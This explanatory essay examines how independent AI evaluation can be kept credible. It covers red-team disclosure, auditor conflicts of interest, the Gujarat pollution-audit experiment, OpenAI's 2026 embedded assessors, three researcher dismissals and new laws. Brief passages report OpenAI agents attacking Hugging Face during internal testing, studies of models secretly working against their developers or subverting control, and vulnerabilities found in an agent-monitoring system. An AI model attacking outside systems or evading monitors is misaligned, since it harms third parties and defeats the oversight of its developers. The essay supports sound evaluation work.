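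Feffer and colleagues therefore suggest questions for companies to answer, including who is in charge of a repair and how anyone will know whether it works. The company can answer the first by naming one developer for each finding, and can largely answer the second with the success rate on sealed prompts. NIST also suggests measuring how often organisations carry out the recommendations of security checks. The chatbot company could report that it has repaired 31 of the red team's 40 findings, in a median of 12 days, and give a reason for each of the other nine.

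### Dangers that can't wait

If an evaluator discovers that a released chatbot gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent, she should immediately give the developers the exact prompt and the steps for reproducing the failure. Keeping the prompt sealed would protect the test but put lives at risk. The test loses little precision even if the red team removes all 20 prompts of that type from the sealed 500, since the standard error of a 9% failure rate rises only from 1.28 to 1.31 percentage points.

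The company should still limit who receives the details. OpenAI warns that revealing a little-known way around a model's safeguards can help people misuse it, and recommends strict control of such information. METR (2026) restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. The chatbot company could tell one developer, the head of security and whoever can switch the feature off, but leave out the quantities in the recipe, which none of them needs. Some outputs can't go into a report at all. For example, Ofcom noted in 2024 that possessing or showing child sexual abuse material was a crime under UK law, with no exception that would let companies test for it directly.

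Developers should first switch off the affected feature or block the request, which is faster than retraining the model. Once they have a permanent fix, evaluators can test it with new prompts.

The evaluator should not need the product lead's permission to report an urgent danger. The company should define "urgent" in writing, for example as likely to cause serious harm before the next regular report. Otherwise, developers could claim that every sealed prompt was urgent. Before a release, the company can often delay the launch instead of opening the prompts early, but delay is not enough if employees already use the model on systems where it could do damage.

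Other companies' models may have the same flaw, since an attack that works on one model often works on others. Majumdar and colleagues propose coordination centres that would send each report to the organisations affected. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports about Llama 3.3. NIST wrote in 2024 that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents. A company that builds its chatbot on another developer's model should therefore agree on an emergency contact with that developer before its red team starts work.

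## Evaluators from outside the company: contracts, money and law

The chatbot company's red team still answers to a chief executive who has promised investors a September launch, and most of its members own shares in the company. An outside evaluator has a different boss and need not own shares. She may also be able to publish her results, which would put more pressure on the chief executive than an internal report does. But she needs the company's permission to test an unreleased model, and she often can't afford to do the work unless the company pays her.

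### Ties that remain

Suppose a testing firm earns $200,000 a year from the chatbot company, which renews the contract nine times out of ten. The next renewal is then worth about ten years of fees to the firm, or $2 million. If a harsh report lowers the chance of that renewal from 90% to 60%, it costs the firm $600,000 on average, three times its annual fee. The firm can recognize this risk even if nobody threatens it. A firm with forty such clients could absorb the loss much more easily than a firm with two.

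Even an unpaid evaluator needs access to the model. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) ask whether evaluators can choose what to test without the provider's approval, publish without restriction, keep testing as new models come out, and attack a model without risking their access to it. A university researcher who relies on free credits from the company can publish what she likes, but the company can decline to renew them.

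The same study examined 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computing power, funding and model access never had more than partial independence. The study rated the arrangements using public documents, so it doesn't show that any evaluator softened a finding to keep access.

An evaluator may have personal ties to the company, such as shares in it or in one of its large investors. She may also want to work there, since few people can test the most advanced models and the companies that build them are eager to hire those who can.

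The company may also have a right to review the evaluator's report before publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A company that can hire three testing firms and publish only the mildest report benefits much as a developer does by testing many model variants on a leaderboard and publishing the best score.

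### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year, and the plants chose and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to try a different arrangement for two years. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of about the same size. One group kept the old system, and the other had new rules:

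- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent technicians returned to some of the plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, fine solid matter in smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by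 an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

The experiment tested the new rules together, so it can't show how much central payment would have achieved without the repeat measurements. A company that pays its red-team contractor through an intermediary but never checks the contractor's work has adopted only some of those rules.

AI testing also differs from pollution measurement. A technician can repeat a chimney reading with the same instrument, but a second red team will think of different attacks and may find different failures even if the first team was honest. Random assignment needs a reasonable number of qualified auditors, and few organisations can test the most advanced models. Gujarat's plants also faced a regulator that could punish them, which is probably why more truthful audits led to less pollution. The old system in Gujarat was largely corrupt, and there is no evidence that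 AI evaluators falsify results on a similar scale. Similar rules might therefore have a much smaller effect on AI testing.

Repeat checks would be the easiest part to copy, at least for scoring. Suppose a contractor reports 23 failures on 500 prompts when careful grading would find 35. If someone else regrades 100 of the 477 answers that the contractor passed, the sample has about a 94% chance of containing at least one of the 12 missed failures. One missed failure could be an honest mistake, but missing several in every test for the same client would call for an explanation. It would also be worth checking whether reported failure rates tend to fall just below a company's limit, as the readings in Gujarat did.

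### Terms that protect the evaluator's judgement

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for a credible independent evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need to be able to ask the model any question and, ideally, to examine its internals. They also need enough time, enough computing power to follow up unexpected results, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the findings. These conditions apply to a particular evaluation, so evaluators could have all of them and still lose their access afterwards. That possibility would give them a reason to be careful about what they write.

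The fee should be the same whatever the evaluator finds, and the company should pay most of it before the results arrive. Otherwise it can withhold the final payment while it argues about the report's wording. Bug bounties also break this rule, but they favor bad results because they pay only for flaws. This helps find flaws, but it gives a poor estimate of how often a model fails because nobody is paid to record a refusal. The second-year bonus in Gujarat avoided both problems by rewarding accurate readings, whether they were good or bad for the plant.

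*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends requiring evaluators to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they assess. It also recommends standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient evaluator. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and have an interest in companies commissioning more of this work. But the rules would also restrict these organisations.

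Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a report, but the conflict of interest remains. An evaluator who owns shares in the company should sell them or leave the scoring to somebody else.

Waiting periods make the prospect of a job at the developer less tempting to an evaluator. The same paper recommends them for moves in both directions, so that a developer's former employee doesn't assess old colleagues' work and an evaluator can't go straight from a favourable report to a job at the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends waiting periods for another reason, to stop an evaluator from taking one company's secrets to a rival. A period of a year or two would serve both purposes but would make it harder to recruit evaluators who expect to change jobs often.

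AI companies often hire the same testing firm for advice and assessment, which makes the two hard to separate. If a firm redesigns a chatbot's filter in March and tests it in June, it is judging its own work. Since 2002, US law has barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would stop a firm from designing a fix and then assessing the same model.

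Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer see the report before publication and have a narrow right to remove sensitive information. The evaluator should decide everything else about publication, and should state whether the deletions affect the conclusions. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a deleted paragraph contained dangerous information, such as a recipe for a nerve agent, or the main reason for thinking the model unsafe.

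### Why some evaluators want to work inside

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a company with continuing access to its models, staff or records. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some risks. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so a test just before release could not have prevented the attack. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures. An evaluator who can only send prompts to a model can't find out whether the company's monitoring covers all of its AI agents, or what happens after an alarm.

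Apollo Research had something to gain from this argument, since it became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors seven weeks later. But evaluators with less access have to trust the company more. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it regards as the best of current practice, evaluators rely heavily on information from the company. At the next level, they see more non-public information and assess the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, though the paper considers the top two levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now. On this scale, a completely independent evaluator may still be unable to detect that the company has misled her.

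Charnock and colleagues describe two early cases. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities Anthropic had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of the researchers later wrote that the agents' work often lacked key details or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

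Kalkar and colleagues object to embedding as a model for independent evaluation in general. They argue that it makes evaluation on the developer's terms seem normal and narrows the purpose of evaluation to what developers consider important. An assessor inside an AI laboratory will probably learn little about how an employer uses the laboratory's model to screen job applicants. This is a good reason to have other evaluators as well, but it doesn't refute the case for embedding evaluators to examine internal testing, which outsiders can hardly do otherwise.

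### From the September pledges to the November contracts

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators whether or not other companies did the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic later partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. If Accenture also earns money by helping clients use Anthropic's models, it will have to keep that business well separated from the staff who evaluate the models.

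OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have different tasks and different access:

- **Apollo Research** will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months.
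- **METR** will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI concedes that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models' internals to help monitor and debug training runs.

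Goodfire's role is closer to development than to independent evaluation, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares the role to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a point in Goodfire's favour, but Goodfire might receive another such offer, which gives it an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Under a rule like NIST's, Goodfire's staff should not run a red team on a model they have helped debug.

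Apollo Research's position is less clear-cut because it has already worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to prevent models from scheming. It will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert control. Knowing those methods will help it do this well, but if it helped shape them, it may be slow to conclude that they have failed. Apollo should therefore report how much of the training under review drew on the earlier work.

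Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI are fairly strong on publication. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can say publicly how any deletions affect its conclusions and which questions it couldn't assess. Its terms on access are weaker. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI chooses which employees the assessors may speak to, and can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property.

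Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mother Jones, one of the harsher critics, discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but its complaint about access is based on terms that the assessors published.

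Charnock and colleagues propose a test of employee-like access. Assessors should be able to see what an employee doing similar work could see, and the company should give them a specific reason if it refuses a request. Under OpenAI's list of approved staff, the assessors instead have to justify each addition. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment, and by this test he seems to be right.

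### Working side by side

Embedding assessors in a company makes both confidentiality and independence harder to protect, because the assessors work close to people with inside knowledge. In the double-blind pilot at Google DeepMind, neither side could see the other's secrets. An embedded assessor is useful because she can see the company's, but she will also see things unrelated to her task, such as product plans. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising assessors, giving them separate rooms and restricting what they can take out of the building. But an escorted assessor is less likely to come across a problem that nobody thought to show her, and employees may say less when a manager is listening.

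Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Under its contract, Apollo Research can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research can report the refusal. This rule keeps gossip out of public reports. But asking for confirmation also reveals to OpenAI what its employees have been discussing, and in a small team it may be easy to guess who said it. Assessors could reduce that risk by asking for the records of every weekend in the quarter, not just the weekend in question.

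People who work together for months also tend to become friends. In the forensic experiment, about 15 minutes with a lawyer was enough to shift experts' scores, and Apollo Research's team will spend four months inside OpenAI. The US nuclear regulator has long limited how many years its inspectors can be stationed at the same power plant. An evaluation organisation could rotate its staff too, and have colleagues who have never worked at the company review the draft report. Rotation takes time because each new assessor has to learn how the company's systems work.

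### The October dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI also said that the misconduct went beyond this, according to the Journal's report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

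The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

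Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. In a letter published on 8 October, all three researchers defended his work with other companies and said that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang's case also seems to have involved a sensitive email. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that she had opened it accidentally and told an executive about it.

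OpenAI answered on 9 October in a statement that appears in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter describes, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It did not specify the breach. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee may have good reasons for talking to an evaluator and still share a document without permission. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were justified without knowing what the three sent or opened.

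The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. It did not, and METR was among the four assessors in November. The effect on remaining employees is harder to observe. They have seen the company dismiss METR's main contact for mishandling sensitive information, without publicly giving details of the breach. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, some will probably say less to the next assessor. The list of approved employees gives the people on it permission to talk, but it may discourage everyone else.

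A company can reduce this danger by giving each contact written permission before the assessment begins, which both sides can refer to in a dispute. The permission should list the systems and documents the contact may discuss, and name a person who will answer questions about anything else within a day. The company should also promise in writing not to punish honest mistakes that the contact reports promptly.

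### What laws and accords require

Governments have started to write rules about outside evaluation, but few of these are both binding and specific about independence.

| Measure | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published in July 2025; voluntary | Signatories have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their highest-risk models |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Large developers of frontier models hire a third party for an independent audit every year |
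| California SB 813 | Passed in September 2026; evaluators need the designation by 2028 | The state designates evaluators that show expertise, independence and documented methods |
| California AB 1405 | Companion to SB 813; registration by 2029 | AI auditors register with the state |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, introduced in July 2026 | Large developers undergo an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce |
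| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | Signatories agree to independent assessments of their safety controls |

Companies can use the EU code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires outside evaluators unless a company's model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the company has looked for qualified evaluators in good time and found none.

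Illinois has the strongest enacted requirement in the table. The law, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires developers to "annually retain a third party", so each developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Gujarat had the same arrangement before the experiment. Illinois's audits won't necessarily be as bad, since AI auditors may care more about their reputations than Gujarat's did. But the state could reduce the risk before 2028 by assigning auditors itself, collecting the fees in a common fund, or paying somebody to repeat part of each audit.

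California's SB 813 sets conditions for evaluators but doesn't oblige any developer to use one, as Kalkar and colleagues point out. A developer that wants a lenient test can use a firm the state hasn't designated, although customers and insurers may come to insist on a designated one. Registration under AB 1405, another California bill, would at least show who is working as an AI auditor. An Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence for evaluators that demonstrate their independence from the AI industry. Many existing testing organisations might find this difficult if the state counted fees and free model access as ties to the industry.

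The FRONTIER AI Act, which Congress has not passed, would combine California's approach with Illinois's by requiring regular assessments of developers and licences for assessors. Its six-month interval suits companies that often change their models better than Illinois's annual audit does, but a company could still release several new versions between assessments.

Executives from Nvidia, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord. Nobody can enforce it, but it may have had some effect. OpenAI presented its November contracts partly as a way to meet its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

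These measures have much less to do with who tests a model inside the company. The EU code comes closest, because it asks signatories to put an executive who is not also responsible for research or product development in charge of monitoring serious risks. That rule covers one senior manager and does not stop the people who train a model from testing it. The accord covers internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor, but it leaves companies to decide how to divide the work among their staff. In Illinois, large developers must also publish a framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If a company added a promise to keep its own red team separate, the annual auditor might be able to check whether it had kept the promise. But nothing in the Illinois provisions on third parties requires this promise, so the engineer could train the chatbot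 and run its internal red team at a company that passes its audit.
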